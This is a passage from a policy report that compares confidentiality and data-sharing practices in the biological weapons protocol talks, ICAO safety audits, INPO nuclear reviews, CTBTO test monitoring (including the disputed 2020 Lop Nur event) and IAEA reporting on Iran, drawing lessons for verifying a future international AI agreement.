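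The US government also had secrets to protect. It had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, and Mahley said that declaring all such work would create an unbearable risk. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant that could have produced biological weapons and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said both were built to study the threat. Rosenberg accuses officials of encouraging companies to complain and then using the complaints to hide the government's own concerns. The State Department had also made the industry more wary of inspectors in 1994, when it arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant and handled the visit badly.

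Other countries might have stopped the protocol anyway. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, blames them for most of the trouble. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken controls on the export of biological equipment. Russia, which Western governments suspected of keeping an illegal weapons programme, wanted to define quantities of germs below which a facility would count as innocent. Developing countries asked for binding promises of aid. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until early 2001, so he had an interest in spreading the blame, but the disputes he describes are documented. In May 2001, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to the earlier draft, which left the disagreements unresolved.

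The failure is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if confidentiality had been the only obstacle. But it shows that strong protection for companies may not bring in a powerful state that expects few benefits and has military secrets to hide. Some industry scientists remained willing to help. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, recruited more than a dozen senior people from drug and biotechnology companies to plan trial inspections that would protect the companies' secrets (CSIS 2004).

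### Aviation audits that became public

The experience of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) suggests that publicity does not drive countries away. This United Nations agency sets safety standards for international flights and audits how well each government enforces them. Its assessments were confidential and voluntary at first, and it moved in stages towards publishing them without losing members.

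| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1999 | Audits become mandatory for all members |
| 2002 | All member governments can read summaries on a secure website |
| 2004 | Members decide that all governments should see the full reports |
| March 2006 | Heads of national aviation authorities agree to publish results within two years, with each country's consent |
| July 2008 | All audited countries have consented |

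The 2006 decision met resistance. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported from the meeting that six African countries, Panama and Cuba wanted governments to share the results among themselves but keep them from the public, because they feared publication would hurt their airlines and tourism. ICAO's Council president, Assad Kotaite, offered them two years to correct their problems before publication, and within half an hour opponents were speaking in favour. The World Bank and the European Commission then announced that only countries that agreed to disclosure would get help with improvements. Kotaite (2006) later wrote in *No room for complacency* that the aviation chiefs of 153 countries had agreed to publish.

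Bill Voss, a senior ICAO official, expected that once some countries signed, others would follow. Some countries had greatly improved their safety systems and wanted people to know, but confidentiality, he said, "hides the heroes". This resembles the unravelling Grossman described among apple sellers. The number of consenting countries rose from 24 at the start of the meeting to 87 by May 2007, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council 2006* (2007). In late March 2008, just after the deadline, ICAO named six countries that still had not consented, including Iran and Zimbabwe. All six had consented by July.

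No country left ICAO over publication. It had 190 members in 2008 and has 193 today. But governments could choose how much to publish. They could release an abridged version of the final report, which averaged 152 pages, or a one-page chart that scored the country from 1 to 10 on eight aspects of safety oversight. AeroSafety World (2008), a magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that by the middle of 2008 only 15 of the 76 countries whose preference was known had chosen the report. In the previous round of audits, 75 of 162 countries had released a full summary report and the rest a shorter one. The documents differed between rounds, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Australia, France and the United Kingdom were among the countries that had released the longer version before and now chose the chart. France had earlier proposed publishing the reports in full.

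The countries that published most were not all among the safest. Indonesia released nothing in the first round, then published a 272-page report. It found that Indonesia had failed to implement 45% of what the auditors checked, compared with a world average of 40%. The European Union had banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, and the Indonesian government may have wanted to show that it was dealing with its problems.

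This was easier for ICAO than it would be for an AI secretariat, for several reasons. Countries could hardly leave the organisation, because doing so would put their airlines' access to foreign airports at risk. ICAO had also made the audits mandatory seven years before it asked anyone to publish them. The full reports remained confidential among governments. And the audits exposed weak laws, missing procedures and a shortage of qualified inspectors, which are embarrassing but of no use to a competitor.

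This case is strong evidence that governments will sometimes let the public see unflattering findings about them. It is weaker evidence about how candid officials will be, because auditors visited each country and so depended less on what officials volunteered. The published counts do not show whether officials became more guarded once they knew that the public would read the results.

### Candour among nuclear operators

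American nuclear power companies have relied on confidential reviews to encourage candour since 1979. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor that year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, interview them and give the plant a grade. INPO gives the report to the plant's owner and shares the grades privately with the heads of other companies. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums, but the public does not see them.

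INPO argues that employees would admit fewer mistakes if outsiders could read what they said. Critics reply that the public cannot tell whether an industry body is too gentle with the companies that fund it. In the 1980s, a campaign group associated with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued for reports on plant incidents that INPO had voluntarily given to the federal nuclear regulator. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the regulator keep them secret, holding that the law protects commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish. The judges did not have to measure how much publication would reduce candour, and nobody has tested this by publishing the reviews of some plants and comparing what their employees say.

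Candour also does not guarantee that anyone acts on what people admit. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company took the problem seriously only after the regulator shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the board, and the company's top executives left.

The industry also had unusual reasons to be frank. Most American nuclear companies served their own regions and hardly competed for customers, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies, which do compete, would worry more about proprietary information. Leading AI laboratories compete for customers and researchers. They might still share reports of dangerous accidents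 under protections like INPO's, because a disaster at one laboratory could bring new restrictions on the others, but they have much less reason to show each other how they train their models.

### What AI training records resemble

The cases differ most in what an outsider could do with the data.

| Case | Sensitive data | Closest equivalent in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence given to the IAEA | How a government learned of a secret site | Tips about hidden data centres |
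| Chemical inspections | Production processes, and the work of some military sites | Chip inventories and the layout of data centres |
| Biological protocol | Strains, production methods and biodefence research | Model weights, training code and workload logs |
| ICAO audits | Weak laws and poor supervision by governments | Audits of how well governments oversee their laboratories |
| INPO reviews | Employees' mistakes and managers' failings | Confidential reports of accidents and near misses |

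Training records are most like the biological secrets. Model weights, like a bacterial strain, are compact, expensive to develop and worth stealing whole. Much of a chemical plant's value lies in large equipment and in experience that a visitor cannot carry away in a few days. Workload logs could also put a falsely accused laboratory in the position Mahley described.

Large AI training runs, however, are much easier to locate than biological work because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Mahley's main argument against the protocol, that inspectors could never list the relevant facilities, is therefore weaker for AI. An AI agreement could also offer the United States and China more in return for the risk to their secrets. Daley cautions that this advantage may not last. Developers can already add new abilities to a model without another training run by giving it more computation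 when it answers questions, and more efficient methods could produce dangerous models below the threshold.

No treaty has yet tried to inspect an industry that, like AI, has secrets as easy to copy as those of biology and facilities as conspicuous as chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that companies might accept such inspections if they help write the rules and have no stake in the forbidden activity. AI companies would not meet the second condition under a strict limit on training, because their business is to build larger models. They would meet it more easily under an agreement like Daley's, which lets them continue if they declare what they are doing.

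Governments may be harder to satisfy than companies. The United States accepted inspectors in commercial chemical plants but narrowed the rules to keep them out of some of its military plants. Such an exception would be much harder to make for AI, because commercial and military work may share the same chips.

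## Does sharing data with every government settle disputes? The nuclear test record

The International Monitoring System (IMS), a sensor network built to detect nuclear tests, supplies its data to all 187 countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments also use their own instruments and intelligence to watch for tests, and they do not have to share what they find. If wide access to data lets governments check accusations, disputes over suspected tests should be easier to settle than disputes over evidence that only a secretariat has seen. The record partly supports this prediction. Shared data have made it obvious when a country stops reporting and have limited what an accuser can plausibly claim, but governments still disagree about whether China carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020.

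### Who may see the data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna coordinates the network. The CTBTO (2026) reports that 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were operating in February 2026. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. These stations can show where and when something exploded. To show that the explosion was nuclear, analysts usually also need data from radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

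All signatories can see what these stations record. Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) requires the secretariat to give every party equal and timely access to all data, raw and processed, and to share its methods of analysis with any party that asks. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, computers issue lists of possible events after one, four and six hours, and analysts send out a corrected bulletin within two days. Radionuclide reports take longer, because the wind may take days or weeks to carry particles to a station.

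Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to member governments, not the secretariat, and has no procedure for calculating an explosion's size. A government that distrusts the secretariat can do its own analysis, but when governments disagree, no official finding settles the matter. Some governments are also better equipped than others to do the analysis. The data network connects Vienna with more than 100 national data centres and tsunami-warning centres, well short of one for each signatory, and the CTBTO offers software and training to countries that lack specialists.

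Article II protects other information. Under paragraph 6, the organisation may ask only for data it needs, must work as unintrusively as it can, and must protect the confidentiality of anything it learns about civil and military activities. Paragraph 7 requires each government to keep confidential whatever it receives in confidence from the organisation, and to use it only in connection with the treaty, but does not specify which data this covers.

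For most members, sharing on this scale costs little, because a leaked recording of a distant earthquake would do them hardly any harm.

The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach 2026), a paper for the German research institute SWP, lists the nine whose ratification is missing, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO already runs the IMS, but members cannot use the treaty's procedures for demanding an explanation or inspecting a site until the treaty is in force.

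Scientists outside government have much narrower access. Under the current terms in the CTBTO's *vDec*, an organisation can obtain only the data it needs for a project the CTBTO has approved, free of charge. It must sign a confidentiality contract and name no more than three people who may request data. It may publish its results but may not publish or share the raw data. The underlying policy, the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, also requires researchers to submit any paper or talk in advance, and gives the secretariat five working days to object. The policy excludes bulletins in which the secretariat has screened events, and anything the secretariat produces for a specific verification case. These terms suit research on earthquakes or the network itself better than they suit checking an accusation in public, because a reader who doubts the result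 cannot get the raw data from its author.

### Fukushima: data for governments only

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, governments received radiation data that the public did not. Butler reported in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* that the CTBTO was sending its members detailed daily measurements of radioactive substances in the air in and around Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. The CTBTO could not publish them because its members had given it a mandate to release radionuclide data about nuclear tests, but not about accidents.

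Lars-Erik De Geer, research director of Sweden's defence research institute, had access to the data and had once run the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit. He thought all of it "should be totally open" and said certain member states wanted everything classified. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, members had agreed to release seismic and hydroacoustic data for tsunami warnings, but he said even that had taken years of discussion.

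Outside specialists might have questioned, for example, De Geer's reading of the measurements. The samples contained a lot of iodine, caesium and xenon, which escape easily from overheated fuel, but no high levels of zirconium or barium. He took this as a sign that no large meltdown had happened yet. In May, the plant's operator acknowledged that fuel in three reactors had melted. The measurements may well have been accurate, and De Geer was expecting more data, but few people outside government could examine his reasoning.

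Austria's weather service announced that it would use CTBTO data in daily public updates on the fallout, and Gerhard Wotawa, a researcher there, believed Austria had the right to do so. De Geer thought Swedish law gave Sweden the same freedom, though he called the confidentiality of the data a "grey zone". When every government has a copy, the one most willing to publish can in effect decide for all the others. This helped the public in 2011, but it would be a reason to keep the number of recipients small for data that could do real harm.

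The official rules changed less. That same week, the CTBTO and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed to cooperate, a step towards using the network in nuclear accidents. The CTBTO now lists tracking radiation worldwide as one use of its data. Approved researchers can study the data, but the terms still forbid publishing the raw measurements.

### Nyonoksa: stations that fell silent

Radionuclide data can also expose military secrets. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site in Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reported that analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American research centre, believed Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The mixture of radioactive substances in the air could have helped foreign governments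 work out what kind of weapon it was.

Russia had seven radionuclide stations in the IMS. Like every member, it owns and operates the stations on its territory. The two closest to the site stopped transmitting on 10 August, just before particles from the blast would probably have reached them, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). By 13 August, only two of the seven were still sending data. By 20 August, two more had resumed and begun sending the missing readings to Vienna.

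Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov argued instead that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that weapons development was outside the CTBTO's mandate. He may have been legally right, because the treaty that would oblige Russia to supply data from its stations and forbid it to interfere with the system was not in force.

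Many analysts suspected that Russia had silenced the stations deliberately. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extremely unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. For illustration, if each of the seven stations had a 5% chance of failing in any given week, at least five would fail in the same week about once in 166,000 weeks. However, Russia blamed a network problem, which can cut off several stations at once. Even so, if such a problem happened once every two years, the chance of one occurring in the week after the accident would be only about 1%.

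Pollack suggested that Russia might have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to hide the engine's design. Russia's weather service later listed four radioactive isotopes it had found in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The list confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but was too short to reveal much else. This fits the idea that Moscow cared more about hiding the design than the accident, though the service might also have published the list in response to public worry.

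Governments expected the data every day, so they noticed at once when it stopped. As in the unravelling argument, silence is most suspicious when the audience knows that the information exists, and here governments also knew when the plume was due. But they could not learn from the gap what the stations would have measured. Equal access to all the system's data is of limited use if a host can interrupt the collection.

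Russia also complained that the CTBTO was meddling by sharing information with the public. The organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, had posted a simulation of the plume's likely path and news about which stations were working, but only governments received the measurements. Even these details let outsiders see how suspicious the timing was.

China has faced a complaint like the one against Russia. In 2020, the US State Department accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. The public version of the department's report referred authorised readers to highly classified intelligence for more information.

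### The accusation against China

American suspicions about Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang, had been growing for several years. In 2019, the State Department reported that China had probably carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it did not accuse China of violating the treaty (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had tried to hide its testing by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban had warned about this method in 1963. He also said China was preparing tests equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

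On the same day, the CTBTO (2026) responded that the IMS had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 11 February, China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China could point to President Trump's announcement in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The American moratorium also allows a return to testing if another state tests, as Rombach notes.

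The seismic evidence came out on 17 February, when Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

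That day, the CTBTO confirmed that its system had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. The IMS can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The two events were far smaller, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO first reported no event consistent with a test and then, 11 days later, announced two events that it could not explain. Perhaps Yeaw had by then given a time, so the staff knew which minute to examine. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they left very different impressions because the first seemed to clear China. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez cited the first statement as further confirmation that no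 seismic event had taken place at the site. Governments could examine the recordings, but most of the public had only the statement.

### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors the world for nuclear tests, found the signal independently. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, usually producing stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. On 22 June, the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when analysts have data from only one high-quality station. Liang reports that NORSAR concluded on 19 February that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

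In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the IMS records again with a method that can detect much weaker signals. The standard detector registers a signal when the ratio of the latest shaking to the average level just before it is high enough. Kitov instead looked for stretches of the record with the same shape as the waveforms of 76 known events in the region. He found 30 possible events in the records for 21 to 23 June, 12 of them on the 22nd.

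The CTBTO's analyst-checked bulletin for the same area listed only one event on 22 June, of magnitude 3.9. It occurred at 10:38, more than an hour after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for one. The bulletin omitted the two events at 09:18, which were the signal in dispute, so a government that relied on it instead of the raw data would not have known about them.

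Kitov's search does not establish what happened at 09:18. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events he found. He knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, and he does not match any of the events to it. Two-thirds of them fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which he takes as a hint that most came from mining and other industry. He also estimates that the CTBTO's catalogue for the region is complete only above about magnitude 4, so it omits many weaker events.

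Satellite images did not help much either. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the research institute CSIS, compared commercial images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched several public databases for seismic events at the site and found none. They note that China could have used another part of the site, or tested in a tunnel without leaving visible signs above ground. Their results neither support nor disprove the accusation.

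### One explosion or two, and where?

Analysts do not even describe the event the same way. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, the CTBTO of two seismic events, and Rombach in August of "two clearly distinguishable explosions". These accounts may be compatible, because an underground explosion can leave a cavity that collapses moments later and shakes the ground again. Rombach himself suggests that such a collapse produced the second signal. But Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two closely spaced earthquakes can look similar.

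The location is also uncertain. Yeaw and Rombach place the event at the test site. The CTBTO published approximate coordinates for both events, and Osugi calculates that they lie well over 100 kilometres from the site. NORSAR traced the signal to the Lop Nur region but could not determine its precise origin.

The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart. If the second event was the collapse of a cavity that the first had created, both happened in the same place and the estimates are wrong by tens of kilometres. Errors that large are plausible for such weak signals, but they would also mean that the estimates can't show whether the events happened at the test site.

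Rombach also writes that national monitoring stations recorded the event and that its pattern matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining explosions. Both claims go further than NORSAR's analysis. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that a single station had recorded the signal and that a natural cause was still possible. NORSAR's technical reading deserves more weight here because Rombach is reviewing the evidence for a policy audience.

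### How large could the explosion have been?

According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated from the signal that the explosion was equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. If China muffled the explosion in a cavity, it was larger, but how much larger depends on the cavity. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that put the greatest recorded reduction in signal at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in rock at a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions. The table applies these factors to NORSAR's range.

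| Setting | Size if the signal corresponds to 3 tonnes | Size if it corresponds to 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| No muffling | 3 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 15 to 30 tonnes | 75 to 150 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 60 to 120 tonnes | 300 to 600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 210 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The largest of these figures is 350 times the smallest. The event could have been an ordinary chemical explosion if the smallest is right, but a nuclear test twice the size the IMS is supposed to be able to identify if the largest is. Sources disagree on the geology too. Rodgers and Bermudez say Lop Nur is built into a salt lake and is therefore suitable for decoupling, while Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock.

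Rombach starts from an American estimate of 10 tons and assumes that the explosion took place in a cavity in rock, which would have muffled it. This raises the estimate to at least 200 to 400 tons. He considers that a strong sign of a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But the higher figure depends on China having muffled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst whom *Science* interviewed, thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking.

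The uncertainty matters because even small tests are useful. According to the 2012 report, explosions below 100 tons can help a country check the safety of its warheads and develop simple low-yield weapons. China has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new one.

### What each side kept back

The public could examine some of the evidence, but the two governments with the most information released little of it.

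| Evidence about 22 June 2020 | Who could examine it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| IMS recordings | Signatory governments, and researchers with a contract | Two very small events of unknown cause |
| Public earthquake databases | Anyone | No event at the test site |
| Commercial satellite images | Anyone able to obtain them | No significant change in one part of the site |
| China's national seismic network | Chinese authorities | Not published |
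| Further American intelligence, if any | The United States, and anyone it chose to tell | Not published |

Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw said he had looked at "additional data". When NPR asked whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, he declined to answer. According to *Science*, such evidence might include pictures of a containment vessel before China installed it, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, or radioactive traces that an American aircraft had collected near the site. Officials have not revealed whether they have any such evidence, and Yeaw's refusal to answer is consistent with the government having decisive secret evidence or none.

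Rombach thinks more information from the United States would allow a better assessment, but accepts that Washington may need to protect its sources and methods. This is the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, and sharing the IMS data did not remove it. The treaty allows governments to use their own intelligence alongside the shared data, so the best-informed members can always claim to know more than the rest.

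China probably has better seismic data than anyone else. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. He suggested encouraging China to point to the relevant recordings. Nearby stations could locate the event far more precisely than a single one several hundred kilometres away. China and Russia also turned down a chance to build confidence when the Biden administration invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to send observers to the American test site in Nevada.

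Rombach argues that the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation makes the accusation more credible. This is reasonable up to a point. If the event was an earthquake, China might be able to show it by releasing a few recordings, with little harm to itself. But China might refuse even if it were innocent, because the same network could reveal permitted experiments at Lop Nur, or because releasing the recordings could set a precedent for answering every American charge.

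### Why the shared data did not end the dispute

Sharing the data did narrow the dispute. In 2019, outsiders had only an official phrase about tests or experiments, but by 2026 they could discuss an event timed to the minute with a measured magnitude, and specialists who worked for neither government could test the US interpretation. The shared data also make an unmuffled test of 500 tonnes or more very unlikely, so the United States has to rely on the argument that the explosion was muffled, or "decoupled". The data also showed the limits of the CTBTO's own first statement.

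The data could not get the two sides to agree because the signal was too weak. Suppose the pattern that NORSAR saw is four times as likely if China carried out a test as if it did not. An analyst who had put the chance of a test at 50% should now put it at 80%, while one who had started at 2% should go up only to about 8%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same data, but the gap between them has grown from 48 percentage points to 72. If the evidence were 1,000 times as likely under a test, their estimates would be 99.9% and 95%, and they would largely agree. The IMS has produced evidence nearly this strong for larger explosions, and it detected all six tests that North Korea declared.

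People had reasons to judge the accusation differently from the start. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told NPR that he took it seriously, partly because of years of construction and other activity at Lop Nur. Someone who thought Washington wanted an excuse to test would have been more sceptical, and seismic data about 22 June could not resolve a disagreement about motives.

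An inspection might have provided stronger evidence. If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask China directly for an explanation, which China would have to give within 48 hours. The United States could also ask the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to send inspectors. Such a request must be based on IMS data, technical information from a country's own monitoring, or both, so the United States would probably have to show the Council more than it has told the public.

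Inspectors could look for underground cavities by measuring small changes in gravity and in how well the ground conducts electricity. The uncertain location would make this difficult, because the treaty's protocol limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. No inspection area could include both positions the CTBTO published. Inspectors would also have to arrive soon, because xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal a nuclear explosion, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event.

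The treaty also provides for governments to give notice of large chemical explosions, which Osugi suggests might prevent suspicions like these. But the notices concern only explosions above 300 tonnes, so an unmuffled blast of the size NORSAR estimated would need no notice.

Even proof of a tiny nuclear reaction might not settle whether China had broken the rules. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty lacks an agreed definition of a nuclear test and that the United States has championed the strictest interpretation, which bans any self-sustaining chain reaction. Liang, however, writes that all the negotiating governments shared that interpretation. China has not argued over the definition, since it denies that any test took place.

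Better detection could eventually make weak signals easier to interpret. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the kind of testing that the US accuses China of hiding. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 made American officials more confident about the 2020 event. If so, part of the case against China rests on comparisons that other governments have not seen. Publishing recordings from such experiments would let foreign seismologists compare them with the signal recorded in Kazakhstan,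 and would reveal less about American intelligence than publishing an intercepted conversation.

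## What happens when inspectors cannot show their evidence? Iran and Syria

Every member government can see the test-ban network's recordings, but the IAEA and the OPCW, which inspect nuclear and chemical sites, keep most of their evidence confidential. In the disputes over Iran's nuclear programme and over a gas attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the most determined critics took their positions early and did not change them when more evidence appeared. Secrecy did more harm among people who were willing to accept a finding but could not see how the inspectors had reached it. It also left both organisations with few ways to disprove charges of bias.

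### What nuclear inspectors may tell, and to whom

Under paragraph 5 of the model text for its safeguards agreements, the IAEA may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns from inspections. It can share information with staff who need it for their work and with its 35-nation Board of Governors, but only as far as its task requires. It may publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree. A country can also ask inspectors to study its most sensitive designs on its own premises instead of taking the drawings away.

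The IAEA may not show its inspection files to any single government. Formally, these rules treat strong and weak governments alike, unlike the draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

In practice, the rules protect the files better than the reports. The agency's reports on Iran go to member governments and should stay confidential until the Board votes to release them, but journalists often get them before then. *Devil in the details?*, a 2016 Brookings commentary, counts dozens of such leaks over several decades. On 13 November 2026, the agency circulated a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press published details the same day in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*.

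### The Parchin arrangement

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran where the agency suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. In July 2015, Iran and six powers made a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day, Iran and the agency agreed on a "Road-map" for settling questions about past weapons work. The IAEA (2015) published the Road-map, which disclosed a separate arrangement for Parchin but did not describe it.

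Two Republican members of Congress, Tom Cotton and Mike Pompeo, demanded the text of this and another "side deal", and Pompeo asked what the Obama administration was hiding. The agency replied that it had hundreds of such confidential arrangements (McIntosh, 2015, *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial*). Its director general, Yukiya Amano, argued that no country would share information with him if he broke his promise of confidentiality to one of them. The American negotiator Wendy Sherman, who had seen drafts of the side deals, told senators that the agency had secret agreements with the United States too, according to HuffPost.

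Amano met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee behind closed doors on 5 August. RFE/RL's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators* reports that the Republican chairman, Bob Corker, left "far less assured" because Amano would not even confirm that inspectors would get into Parchin. Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, found the meeting helpful but "not a substitute for seeing the document". Ted Cruz, a Republican presidential candidate who attended part of a separate briefing by Sherman, said that the details gave no comfort and that the deal amounted to taking the Iranian leader's word.

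Two weeks later the arrangement leaked. The Associated Press first reported that inspectors would not be allowed into the site and would have to rely on Iranian technicians. It then published a transcript, *Text of draft agreement between IAEA Iran on inspections at Parchin*, of a draft that two officials said matched the final version. Under the draft, Iran would supply photographs, videos and environmental samples, which are swabs or scrapings that can hold traces of uranium. Seven samples would come from inside one building and others from two points outside the complex. Iran would use its own equipment, built to the agency's specifications, and the agency would provide the containers and seals. Amano would then visit as a guest of the Iranian government.

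Corker said that the IAEA had never made such an arrangement before. His statement was issued through the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the week he announced his opposition to the nuclear deal. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015), Amano denied that he had handed inspections to Iran and called the arrangements "technically sound". He could not explain why they were sound, because the text was still officially secret. The draft required the agency to "ensure the technical authenticity" of the work without saying how, so readers could not tell whether inspectors would watch every swab on camera or Iranian officials would simply mail samples to Vienna.

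In September 2015, Iranian technicians took the samples and Amano visited the building. The agency said it had monitored the sampling and could vouch for the samples. In December, Amano reported that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's explanation of the building's purpose. A procedure that critics called self-inspection had therefore produced evidence against Iran. The Board closed the inquiry that month, although inspectors still lacked satisfactory answers to important questions, according to *Vigorous Verification in Iran* (Hibbs, 2016).

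Publishing the procedure in July would probably have helped. Amano could have described who would take each sample, how his staff would watch and who would seal the containers, and none of this would have revealed anything about Iranian weapons or factories. Engineers and former inspectors could then have debated whether the method was sound. Instead, the public learned about it from a leak that left out the most important step. Amano's fear of setting a precedent was reasonable, but the model agreement binds the agency and not the inspected country, so Iran could probably have published the procedure itself. A country that wanted to dispel suspicion might have done so, but an Iranian member of parliament warned the agency not to disclose it.

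### Shorter reports after the nuclear deal

When the deal took effect in January 2016, inspectors gained wider access to Iran, but the public learned less about what they found. *Iran's Nuclear Veil* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2017) compares the agency's reports from before and after that date. The earlier reports were often more than 20 pages long, while the first new one was seven.

| Subject | Earlier reports | Reports under the deal |
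|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium gas | Amount produced, growth since the last report, and an annex on where it went | A statement that the stock had not exceeded 300 kg |
| Research on advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Models, numbers installed and uranium fed in | A statement that the work followed Iran's plan |
| Inspections | Sites, dates, methods and open questions | A statement that inspectors had visited sites and other locations |

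The new reports stated findings but left out most of the data behind them. An outside analyst could no longer tell whether Iran held 50 kg of uranium or 299 kg, although the difference affects how quickly it could make material for a bomb.

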